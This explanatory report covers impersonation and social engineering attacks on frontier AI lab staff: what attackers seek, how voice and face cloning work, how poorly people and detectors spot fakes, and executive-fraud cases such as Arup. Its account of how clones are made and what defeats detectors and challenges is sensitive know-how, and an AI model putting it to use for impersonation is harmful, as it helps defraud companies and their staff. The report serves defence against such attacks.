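# Impersonation and social engineering attacks on frontier AI lab staff

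## What attackers want from AI lab staff and how deception gets it

Social engineering means deceiving or manipulating a person into giving access or taking an action, rather than breaking a technical control. An attacker may phone pretending to be a colleague who has lost a password, write as a recruiter, appear on a video call with an executive's face, or apply for a job under someone else's name. Frontier AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees and contractors are natural targets because they work every day with company assets that outsiders cannot easily build or buy.

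The labs take the threat seriously, though their precautions are stronger evidence of worry than of losses. According to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for roles monitoring its own staff. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gives employees counterintelligence training, which covers honeypots (seductions staged to extract secrets).

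### Weights, secrets and decisions

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model without repeating the training. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at the research organisation RAND, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, before the cost of talent and infrastructure. Running a finished language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (fragments of words), so $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief also escapes the lab's controls, because the lab can monitor only what passes through its own service, and further training can remove a model's refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026)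 pointed out that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give a developer reason to be careful.

It is less clear how long a stolen copy keeps its value. Nevo thought that theft might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be, but for most thieves that estimate now looks high. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, less than one year ahead of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. A thief who only wants a good model can therefore wait. But these benchmark comparisons may miss unreleased models. Nevo's main fear was also that somebody would use a dangerous model to do something terrible, and the lab having a better model a few months later would not prevent that.

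Research secrets are unpublished methods, results and plans that would help a rival build a comparable model. Some are short enough to pass on in conversation, which is never true of weights. For a competitor they are probably the better prize. A company that sold a service built on stolen weights would risk exposure and a lawsuit, whereas a method picked up over dinner is hard to trace and helps with the next model as well as the present one. (This is an inference from incentives; thieves seldom publish their preferences.)

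An attacker may also want to change what a lab does. Somebody at the company decides whom to pay, which customers may use a restricted model, when to release a new one, and whether to halt a training run or switch off a safeguard. The attacker need not copy anything, because one false instruction that a subordinate believes may be enough. A criminal would mostly want the payment, while a rival or a hostile state might gain from a delay or a weakened safeguard. Some expert opinion supports the idea that states might want to damage AI developers as well as steal from them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, gave the most importance to a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets.

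Criminals after money may not need the weights, because they can sell a working login. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, described a trade that Google's threat researchers call LLMjacking, in which criminals steal the credentials a company uses for a commercial model and resell the access, leaving the company with the bill. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals that reached $1 million at some organisations. States and competitors have reason to be more patient. Constantin reported that Anthropic warned investors, before its stock market listing in November 2026, that both might put pressure on its staff.

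### Who can reach them

Labs publish little about who holds which permissions, but the usual arrangement at a large software company is a rough guide. Each employee has an account, and the groups it belongs to determine what it can open. Nearly everyone can read the internal chat and many of the shared documents, which contain many research secrets. Researchers and engineers can read much of the code. Far fewer people can read the weights, mainly the engineers who run training and those who keep the model running for customers. The programs that load the weights also have automated accounts that can read them. Administrators may not need to open any of this themselves, but they can give others access, which makes them nearly as useful to an attacker as the people who have it.

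Labs also restrict access to their buildings. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to reporting that Constantin summarised. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. These measures do little to stop someone who is authorised to be inside. Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that in October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room.

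Outsiders have much of the same access. Contractors may hold ordinary staff accounts, and cloud providers administer machines on which AI companies train and serve models. Many companies outsource their help desks, whose staff can reset the passwords of people they have never met. Greig reported that in October 2026 intruders broke into a cloud provider used by Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and runs models for more than 10,000 customers but is not itself a frontier lab. The intruders used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised workload there that exposed further customer data.

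The number of people with access also matters. Nevo offered Rodriguez and Harris a calculation about a lab that gives 50 employees full read access to the weights and is 98 per cent confident in each of them. If the 50 cases are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves about a 64 per cent chance of a leak. The 98 per cent is an illustration, not a measurement, and the result depends heavily on it. At 99.9 per cent, the chance of a leak drops to about 5 per cent. Limiting access to ten people, at the original 98 per cent, reduces it to about 18 per cent.

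Nevo was thinking of employees who steal because of a bribe, extortion or an ideology. The security term "insider" is broader and covers anyone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses it willingly, under pressure or unknowingly. Deception works on the last group, so even if a lab chose 50 perfectly loyal people, an attacker might still fool any of them.

### The sequence of an attack

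Social engineering attacks tend to follow the same sequence, though attackers may skip or return to steps. The attacker first researches who has access or can grant it, who reports to whom, which suppliers the company uses, and what people there are working on. AI researchers are rather exposed at this stage because papers name their authors and professional networking sites show their careers.

Attackers use their research to build a pretext, an invented identity and story that make the request seem normal. The pretext has to explain why this person is asking and why the usual route won't work.

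The attacker then contacts the target, for example by phishing, which is the use of deceptive messages to obtain a login or get harmful software run. It is called spear phishing when aimed at a chosen person, and voice phishing when done by telephone or voice message. Attackers can also use a deepfake, which is synthetic audio or video that imitates a real person, in a call or video meeting. Other attackers avoid speaking to anyone. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that some people scatter USB sticks in an organisation's parking lot and wait for a curious employee to plug one in, and said this had happened at several nuclear sites in the United States.

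The attacker then asks for an action, usually a small one that the target does anyway, such as signing in, resetting an account, opening a file, approving a payment or answering a technical question. Technical controls often fail to stop it because the software can detect only that a legitimate user did something permitted.

In the last step, the attacker uses what the deception obtained, and the target may be someone other than the first victim. A stolen login can let the attacker read messages and use them to build a better pretext for deceiving someone with more access. The attacker can also pass the login on, as in the trade that Greig described, where some groups specialise in getting in and give the access to others who sell it. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Fireworks' own bulletin, reported that the first October intrusion at the company began with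 stolen internal credentials. The attackers used them to reach secrets (the digital keys that let people and programs log in to other services) belonging to a small number of customers. Neither 杨 nor Greig reported how the attackers got the credentials, so the case shows how a stolen login can be used but cannot count as an example of deception.

### Recognising a person and authenticating one

People recognise a colleague by voice, face, turns of phrase and shared memories. Recognition fails when someone else can reproduce these features, as a deepfake does. Authenticating a colleague means checking for something that only the real person holds or controls, such as a device or a phone number that the company recorded earlier. A perfect copy of a finance director's voice does not help an attacker answer calls to the director's phone.

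The simplest use of this difference is the call-back check, in which the recipient confirms a request by contacting the supposed sender through an address or number already on file. Using details already on file matters most, because a number the caller has just supplied leads back to the caller.

Some authentication methods resist deception better than others. A password is weak because its owner can give it away, for instance by typing it into an imitation of the company's sign-in page. A passkey, which is a login credential held on a device, works only with the genuine site, so its owner cannot give it to a fake one. But somebody has to issue the passkey, and reissue it when a device goes missing. If a help-desk worker registers a new device because the caller sounds like the employee, an attacker who imitates that employee's voice gets a real credential that will pass every later check.

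Authentication also confirms only who is making a request, not whether the request is legitimate. An executive may be acting under threat, or an engineer may have taken a bribe. For these cases companies use two-person approval, which requires two authorised people to consent separately to a sensitive action. It also works against impersonation, provided that the second person checks the request independently.

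### The public record on stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues wrote that as of December 2025 there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft, though there had been other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. As of early December 2026, there still appears to be no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft from a frontier lab.

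Fireworks said on 9 November that its early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨 lists unfinished model weights of a few customers among the data that the intruders accessed. The intruders therefore reached weights at a company whose business is looking after them, though accessing weights does not necessarily mean stealing them, and a customer's unfinished model falls far short of a frontier lab's best one.

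How reassuring the labs' clean record should be depends on the probability *q* that a theft would become public. Silence is expected if no theft has happened and has probability 1 − *q* if one has, so it multiplies the odds of a past theft by 1 − *q*. Someone who initially put the probability of a past theft at 10 per cent should lower it to about 1 per cent if *q* is 0.9, but only to about 8 per cent if *q* is 0.2.

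Nobody has measured *q* for model weights. It presumably falls as the attacker's skill rises, and RAND's security levels for protecting weights range from SL1, against amateurs, to SL5, against the most capable states. For the most skilled attackers, *q* is probably low. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the lab has to notice the copying, and then the lab or a government has to disclose it.

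The SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, gives an idea of how badly this can go. Attackers whom analysts link to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a way in through the updates of a widely used program, and then picked out more than 200 organisations, including Microsoft and several US government departments, for closer attention. They had an estimated 14 months before anyone caught them. Even afterwards, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris, outsiders could not fully establish what had gone, because governments often keep such losses classified and companies try to play them down. The expert ranking by Gekker and colleagues points the same way for AI, with better sharing of incident reports between labs, industry and government in second place for importance. (Some of its authors work for a firm that sells security services to labs and could profit from parts of the agenda, as they disclose.)

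A company that does report a breach may also not know its extent. According to 杨, Fireworks' first notice, on 9 October, confirmed only that someone had accessed internal secrets, and the company had found no sign by then that model data had leaked. It first mentioned the unfinished weights in its update a month later.

*q* is probably much higher for criminals. A thief who wants money from stolen weights has to offer them to buyers or threaten to publish them, and both are hard to keep secret. The public record is therefore fair evidence that no criminal group has stolen a leading model and tried to profit from it. It is poor evidence about states, because a state could run a stolen copy on its own machines and never tell anyone.

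## How voices and faces are cloned, and whether anyone can tell

Copying a well-known voice has become cheap. In January 2024 an automated call in a copy of President Biden's voice told voters in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary, and the man who made the audio received $150 for it, according to Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. That attack only required playing a recording. An attacker who wants something from an AI lab's help desk or finance team usually has to hold a conversation, which is harder to fake.

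### Copying a voice

Voice cloning begins with an encoder, a neural network that turns a recording into a list of numbers describing the speaker. Developers train it to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person, whatever the person says, and dissimilar lists for recordings of different people. Speaker-recognition software uses the same kind of list. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested six such programs, which use between 192 and 512 numbers per voice. The usual measure of how similar two lists *a* and *b* are is their cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

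A second network, the decoder, then uses the list of numbers to generate speech that sounds like the target. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains that the decoder can apply the voice either to new text or to another recording. An impostor can therefore type words for the decoder to speak (text-to-speech), or talk normally and have the listener hear the target's voice (voice conversion).

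Voice conversion suits live deception better than text-to-speech. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) rates text-to-speech as unsuitable for it because typed text carries little of the rhythm and stress of natural speech, whereas conversion keeps the impostor's own rhythm and stress. Streaming converters now add less than a tenth of a second of delay, which most listeners would probably not notice, since English speakers talking face to face leave about a quarter of a second between turns. Converted speech retains traces of the impostor's real voice, which may help investigators later.

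A voice converter can make an impostor sound like a chief executive, but the impostor still has to know what to say when asked about last week's meeting. A short demand is therefore easier to fake than a long unscripted conversation. The voice itself may also become easier to recognize as fake the longer someone hears it. In the 2025 experiments by Barrington and colleagues, listeners judged more accurately whether a voice was real when the clip was longer or the speech was unscripted.

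The length and quality of the sample also limit how good a clone can be. *DF-Captcha* (2022) came with a demonstration call in a chief executive's voice, cloned from three seconds of audio, but one successful call doesn't show that three seconds is reliably enough. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, estimates that a recognisable likeness takes a few seconds of audio, and that a voice that stays convincing through a whole call takes roughly 10 to 60 seconds of clean, connected speech. It also describes a 2026 Barcelona Supercomputing Center test on everyday speech, in which one system's output lost about 31 per cent of its similarity to the speaker when the sample was cut from 7.7 to 5.5 seconds.

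Nobody seems to have counted how much public audio of AI lab leaders exists, but it is clearly far more than a minute. Several of them give podcast interviews that run for an hour or longer, and a single hour is 60 times the upper end of Notebookcheck's range. Tang and Groh needed only interviews and podcasts on YouTube to clone 100 public figures. Many researchers have a recorded conference talk online. The engineers and administrators with the most useful permissions may have no public recordings at all, but this protects them little, because an attacker can get a sample from a voicemail greeting or an unsolicited call, as Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *PITCH*, point out. (An attacker would in any case more often want to sound like somebody's boss.)

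### Replacing a face

Live face replacement software alters the webcam picture frame by frame. It finds the impostor's face, tracks its position and expression, generates the target's face to match, and blends this into the frame. The video-call program receives the altered picture as if it came from the camera. Some programs need a model trained in advance on the target's face, and such models already circulate for public figures, according to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026). Others need only photographs, sometimes just one.

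Working from one picture makes the fake slower to produce and lower in quality. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports that one such method took 11 to 12 minutes to process ten minutes of high-definition video, slightly too slow for a live call. Lowering the resolution made it fast enough and also made the fake look better. Blurry video therefore helps the impostor, and most people are used to seeing it on ordinary calls.

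The weak points of deepfake video are mostly things that rarely appear in the generator's training images. Firc and colleagues list flicker, errors along the edge of the replaced area, failures when a hand or other object passes in front of the face, and a face that looks less like the target's when the head turns far to one side. Someone who sits still and looks into the camera avoids most of these problems. Fraudsters have succeeded with deepfake video, most famously in the call that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million.

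### How well people do

Older research found that people detect deepfakes only slightly better than chance. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers on images, video, audio and text. As quoted in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), its 86,155 participants had an overall accuracy of 55.5 per cent, where guessing gives 50, and did best on audio, at 62 per cent. The average mixes fakes of very different ages and quality, so it is a poor guide to how well people can detect fakes from any one current tool.

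In 2025 Barrington and colleagues used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two recordings of each, and ran two listening tests. In the first, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were artificial. The median listener answered "same" every time when both clips were genuine and came from one person, 83 per cent of the time when the pair included a clone, and 11 per cent of the time when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. In the second test, another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the genuine voices.

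Asking whether two recordings are of the same person comes closer to a scam call, because people who answer the phone seldom wonder whether the caller is software. Tang and Groh put this question to 1,290 listeners. In 59 per cent of responses, the listener took a clone for the person it imitated. Listeners accepted two genuine recordings of one person only 69 per cent of the time, presumably because a voice varies from one interview to the next. Clones therefore passed a little over four-fifths as often as genuine recordings, about the same ratio as in the other experiment.

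Most of these listeners did not know the voice. In 78 per cent of the judgments in Tang and Groh's study, the listener had not correctly picked out the speaker from four names. Earlier research that they cite found that people match familiar voices more accurately, so two engineers who talk every day may be harder to fool with clones of each other's voices. A new employee who has heard the chief executive at a couple of company meetings is probably closer to a listener who doesn't know the voice.

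To see how detection has changed over time, Müller and Choong ran an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments on genuine speech and on fakes from 138 systems, and compared the results with a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, but accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent, so players now mistook more than a third of real recordings for fakes. On fakes from commercial systems, accuracy was only 61.3 per cent, almost exactly what Barrington and colleagues had found a year earlier. Half the clips were fake and the players knew they were looking for fakes, so the results may exaggerate how much people distrust real speech. Even so, a lab that only tells its staff to be suspicious should expect them to turn away some real colleagues.

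People who build AI systems may be only slightly better than others at recognising fake voices. Players who rated themselves as computing experts scored about 4 percentage points higher than everyone else. Practice with immediate feedback improved players' accuracy for around 20 rounds, after which it levelled off at roughly 71 per cent. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake voices without making their answers any more accurate. For faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy reached 62.2 per cent in experiments designed to improve detection, which is better than guessing but still far too low for a security check.

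Realistic scripts may make synthetic voices even harder to detect. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, had human speakers and synthetic voices read the same ten-to-fifteen-second openings of scam calls, with pauses and filler words. Listeners classified 37.5 per cent of the clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. But there were only 22 listeners and 16 clips, with two synthetic voices and two human ones, so a few misleading voices could account for the result. Listeners relied heavily on hesitations and emotional tone, which the synthetic voices also had.

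People are somewhat better at telling deepfakes from genuine recordings when they can see the speaker. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports 72 per cent accuracy on deepfake videos and 79 per cent on genuine ones. Viewers felt equally confident in their judgements of both.

All of these experiments used recordings, and live calls are much less studied. Fortune's *2026 deepfakes outlook forecast* (2025) predicted that software would soon synthesise entire video-call participants in real time. Six months later, *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) reported on video calls between 200 people and AI agents that can hold a whole conversation without a human operator. The participants had not been warned, but afterwards 80.5 per cent said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, and only 1 per cent said they never had.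 The signs they mentioned most often were unnatural movement and tone of voice.

This is the most encouraging result in the field, but it applies poorly to attacks that impersonate a colleague. The faces were stock characters, so participants had no reason to recognise them. The agents took 3.79 seconds on average to reply, a delay that a human impostor using a voice converter would not have. The researchers also asked participants how long they had taken to realise that they were talking to an AI agent, which revealed the answer to anyone who had not realised.

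*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes the experiment closest to a real scam call, though it involved only seven pairs of relatives or friends. In staged calls, one member of each pair heard the other's cloned voice from a trusted number. The calls were highly persuasive. The voice and number seemed to confirm each other, although an attacker can fake both. The participants saw no immediate defence except a codeword agreed in advance, which works because cloning someone's voice doesn't reveal what they know.

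### Detectors outside the laboratory

An automated detector scores how suspicious each recording is, and its user chooses the threshold at which it flags a recording as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings. Researchers therefore often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine recordings flagged. Another common measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine recording. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation.

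Some commercial detectors have very low reported error rates. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper about the company's own product, reports an equal error rate of 0.14 per cent on ASVspoof 5, a large public test set. It cites *Speech DF Arena* (2025), a common leaderboard, for rival commercial detectors' rates of 0.38 to 0.79 per cent. The product's accuracy was at least 99.69 per cent in all 12 telephone and audio-compression conditions, which partly addresses the concern about phone lines. The product also came first on an outside leaderboard that keeps its answers secret, although the company concedes that a test of 4,524 English clips cannot show how a detector behaves across languages, channels and generators.

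Detectors have done far worse on material unlike their training data. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that detectors with 99 per cent accuracy on an ASVspoof test had equal error rates above 50 per cent on outside recordings, which is worse than chance. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises a benchmark of deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024. Open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on it, enough to reduce a detector with an AUC near 1 to guessing, and no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy.

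False alarms can be as troublesome as misses. *AUDDT* (2025) tested one detector on many datasets and found an average accuracy of 70.73 per cent on speech deepfakes. The detector also flagged 82 per cent of genuine speech as fake when enhancement software had cleaned it up. Meeting programs commonly filter noise out of speech, so an office that ran such a detector on its video calls might get false alarms about many of its own staff.

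*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) gives two reasons for failures of this kind. The first is that developers can collect examples from only some of the possible combinations of generator, language, microphone and phone line, and new generators keep adding combinations. More and better data would reduce this problem. The second is that improved generators and poor channels make real and fake speech overlap statistically, so no detector could separate all of it, even with better data.

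Detection is harder still on live calls. Phone and conference systems narrow the frequency range, adjust the volume, cancel echoes and patch over lost data, according to *Defense Against Synthetic Speech* (2026). A detector also has to flag a fake before the target acts, though an alarm several minutes later may still help an investigation. When Barrington and colleagues ran off-the-shelf detectors on recordings of their video calls with AI agents, the best audio detector had an equal error rate of 23 per cent and the best video detector 33 per cent. The best text detector had a rate of 8 per cent on one of the two groups of agents, but it would be useless against a human impostor, whose words are not AI-generated.

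These results are largely compatible, because the worst failures mostly involve public research models on unfamiliar material, while the best scores come from a commercial product on established test sets. A lab thinking of buying a detector would want to know how it performs on live converted speech, over the lab's own meeting software, from a cloning tool newer than the detector, and benchmark scores don't measure that.

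### Asking the caller to do something difficult

The person who receives a call can actively test the caller by asking for something that is easy for a human but hard for the software. *DF-Captcha* proposed this in 2022, with examples such as turning the head far to the side or pressing on the nose. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) developed the idea for audio, on the grounds that phoning a victim is easier than arranging a video call.

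Mittal and colleagues tested 20 vocal tasks, including whispering and speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth. They recorded 100 people and made 1.6 million fakes from the recordings. The machine detector had an AUC of 0.56 on ordinary speech, hardly better than guessing, and 0.887 with the ten most useful tasks. On a harder selection of clips, people were right 72.6 per cent of the time working alone, and 84.5 per cent when they saw the detector's result and deferred to it when unsure. The detector alone was right 87.7 per cent of the time, so keeping a human in charge slightly reduced accuracy.

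Firc and colleagues ran 108 live sessions with six volunteers. Of these, 36 were genuine and 72 used one of two face-replacement programs. A detector separated fake from genuine faces with an AUC of 0.878 when the volunteer sat still and 0.988 when they made a random series of movements. The full system wrongly accepted two of the 72 attacks. Attackers also took about a second longer than genuine users to complete each action, though part of that was software delay.

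Covering part of the face with a hand, a challenge that earlier work had recommended, made detection worse. It lowered the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840 against a program with a feature that keeps hands in front of the replaced face. That feature is probably the cause, but the researchers did not repeat the test with it off. Vocal tasks have also become less effective. The voice converter that Mittal and colleagues used defeated six of the nine tasks from *Deepfake CAPTCHA* within about a year. A company that writes a fixed list of challenges into its procedures would need to test the list regularly against current software.

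A junior employee may not dare to ask someone who looks like the chief executive to turn sideways and whisper, and an impostor can refuse or blame a bad connection, so challenges probably work only where everyone expects them. Honest callers would also be rejected regularly, since four of the 36 genuine sessions in Firc and colleagues' experiment failed the test.

### What an alarm is worth

Most calls to a lab's staff are genuine, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose staff receive 10,000 calls, of which 5 are fakes, and a detector flags 95 per cent of fakes and 1 per cent of genuine calls. It will flag 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 fakes and 0.01 × 9,995 = 99.95 genuine calls. The probability that a flagged call is fake is 4.75 / (4.75 + 99.95), or about 4.5 per cent. Employees who had investigated 50 alarms and found two fakes might reasonably start to ignore the detector.

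The five fakes are an assumption, since labs do not publish such counts. Keeping that number fixed, the published error rates give very different results:

| Error rates applied to the 10,000 calls | Fakes flagged (of 5) | Genuine calls flagged | Flagged calls that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example: 5% missed, 1% false alarms | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% |
| Neural Defend's product on ASVspoof 5: 0.14% each | 4.99 | 14 | 26% |
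| Face challenges, Firc and colleagues: 2.8% missed, 11.1% false alarms | 4.86 | 1,110 | 0.4% |
| Best audio detector on calls with AI agents: 23% each | 3.85 | 2,299 | 0.2% |

Even with the accuracy Neural Defend reports on a standard test set, about three in four alarms would be false. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector in the worked example would have to flag no more than about one in 2,100 genuine calls.

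A company can make alarms much more reliable by screening only the calls that ask for money, a login or restricted files. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 calls do so, including all five fakes. The detector from the worked example then flags, on average, 4.75 fakes and about one genuine call, so five alarms in six are right. At that rate, it makes sense to stop the conversation and make a call-back check, which takes a few minutes when the alarm is false.

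An unflagged call deserves less trust than the worked example suggests. In that example, the detector misses an average of 0.25 fakes among 9,895 unflagged calls, or about one in 40,000. But this assumes that it catches 95 per cent of fakes, which is its average rate in a test. An attacker targeting a frontier lab may be able to try several clones on commercial detectors beforehand and use one that passes, and the detector could have almost no chance of catching that clone. An unflagged call that asks for a payment or a password reset therefore needs the same call-back check as a flagged one.

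## Fraud by impersonated executives

Criminals were writing to finance departments in the chief executive's name long before voice cloning was possible. An employee who doubted such a message would want to speak to the sender, and a fraudster with cloning software can now take that call. None of the well-documented cases involves a frontier AI lab, but they are still the best evidence of how people respond to a fake boss at work, when they are busy with other things and haven't been told to listen for fakes.

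### Arup

Arup is a London-based engineering firm with more than 18,000 employees. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The employee was suspicious but agreed to join a video meeting. The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* reports that four to six other staff appeared in the meeting. The employee's doubts faded on seeing the finance chief and several colleagues, according to China Daily (2024), but all of them were fakes.

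Hong Kong police superintendent Baron Chan told reporters that the fraudsters had prepared the deepfake video in advance, using public footage of the executives from YouTube, and that it involved no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The false finance chief spent most of the meeting giving instructions and then ended it in a hurry, as a busy executive might well do, which left little room for questions. The fraudsters sent further payment instructions through a messaging app, so the recording did not have to contain every detail.

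Within a week the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts. The fraud was discovered only when staff in Hong Kong contacted headquarters, according to a public warning by the Macao government. Police received a report on 29 January and had made no arrests when they described the case in early February.

The employee was right to be suspicious at first, but made the mistake of settling the doubt through a meeting that the suspicious sender had arranged. A call to the finance chief's usual number would very probably have ended the fraud before the first transfer, since contact with headquarters did end it after the fifteenth. The failure in Arup's payment procedures is less clear, because the company declined to give details during the police investigation and the press did not report whether anyone else had to approve the transfers. If a second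 person did approve them, that person either believed the same story or relied on the first employee's word.

In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" and said the attackers had not compromised any of the firm's systems or affected any data. Greig later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took about 45 minutes and was not very convincing, but the Arup fraudsters had not needed a live deepfake.

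China Daily reported that a second Hong Kong multinational, after Arup, lost HK$4 million (about $500,000) in May 2024, when a deepfake finance chief in a sham video meeting told an employee to transfer the money.

### The $129 million indictment

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), police in Spain and the United Kingdom had arrested them between June and September, and requests for their extradition were pending. The details below are therefore allegations that no trial has tested. (The release's "super intelligence" is an odd choice of words. AI researchers use the term for systems far more capable than any human, whereas the alleged fraud needed only imitations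 of voices and faces.)

The indictment covers July 2024 to February 2026. Prosecutors say the group looked for employees who could transfer large sums, often in accounting departments. The group would e-mail them in the chief executive's name and ask for help with a confidential transaction, according to Newsday's *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Sometimes the group sent messages through an electronic signature service such as DocuSign, which presumably made the deal look more official. The group followed up with a phone or video call, using AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face.

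The supposed chief executive then referred the employee to a lawyer at a large international firm. Another member of the group played the lawyer and told the employee to wire the money. *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Soall mostly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script, which included lines meant to stop victims from discussing the calls with colleagues. The money went to accounts in nine countries, and the group converted it into cryptocurrency to hide its origin.

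The lawyer was the cleverest part of the alleged scheme, and it didn't depend on AI. An employee who spoke to both the false chief executive and the lawyer seemed to have two sources, one of them a professional from outside the company, but had learned of the lawyer from the false chief executive. The lawyer's confirmation couldn't help the employee tell whether the deal was real, because a lawyer would confirm it either way. Calling the law firm's published switchboard would have been a real check.

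ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists six of the alleged losses:

| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

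These losses add up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total, and average $5.3 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about 24 companies paid. Prosecutors probably chose some of the larger losses, so the number of victims may be several times higher. But Newsday reports that the group targeted thousands of companies. If it targeted 2,000, 24 victims would be a success rate of about 1 per cent, and even 100 would be only 5 per cent. Most of the companies therefore seem to have paid nothing, though many may have ignored an e-mail and never heard a cloned voice.

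In October 2024, an employee of a large New York investment firm received a message from someone posing as the chief executive about a deal that required a nondisclosure agreement, and was told to contact the lawyer. The employee believed the story and authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped the payment, according to Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*. Edelson does not explain what made the department suspicious. The firm kept its money because a department outside the conversation could still block the payment.

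### Ferrari, WPP and LastPass

Three other companies are known to have stopped attempts in 2024. In July, Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received WhatsApp messages and then a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, including his southern Italian accent. The caller asked for help with a confidential acquisition and said the number was unfamiliar because the deal had to stay secret. The executive noticed that the voice sounded slightly mechanical and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

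Fraudsters made a more elaborate attempt on the advertising group WPP, the Guardian reported in May 2024. They opened a WhatsApp account with a picture of the chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to set up a Microsoft Teams meeting with the head of one of the group's agencies. In the meeting, they used a cloned voice and YouTube footage of another senior executive, and posed as Read off camera in the text chat. They asked the agency head to set up a new business, in order to get money and personal details. WPP said the vigilance of its staff, including the executive targeted, had prevented the fraud, but did not describe a particular check.

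LastPass, which makes a password manager, reported in April 2024 that an employee had received calls, texts and at least one voicemail on WhatsApp from someone impersonating its chief executive, Karim Toubba. The employee noticed that Toubba would not normally use WhatsApp for business and that the messages pressed for urgent action. The employee did not respond and told the security team.

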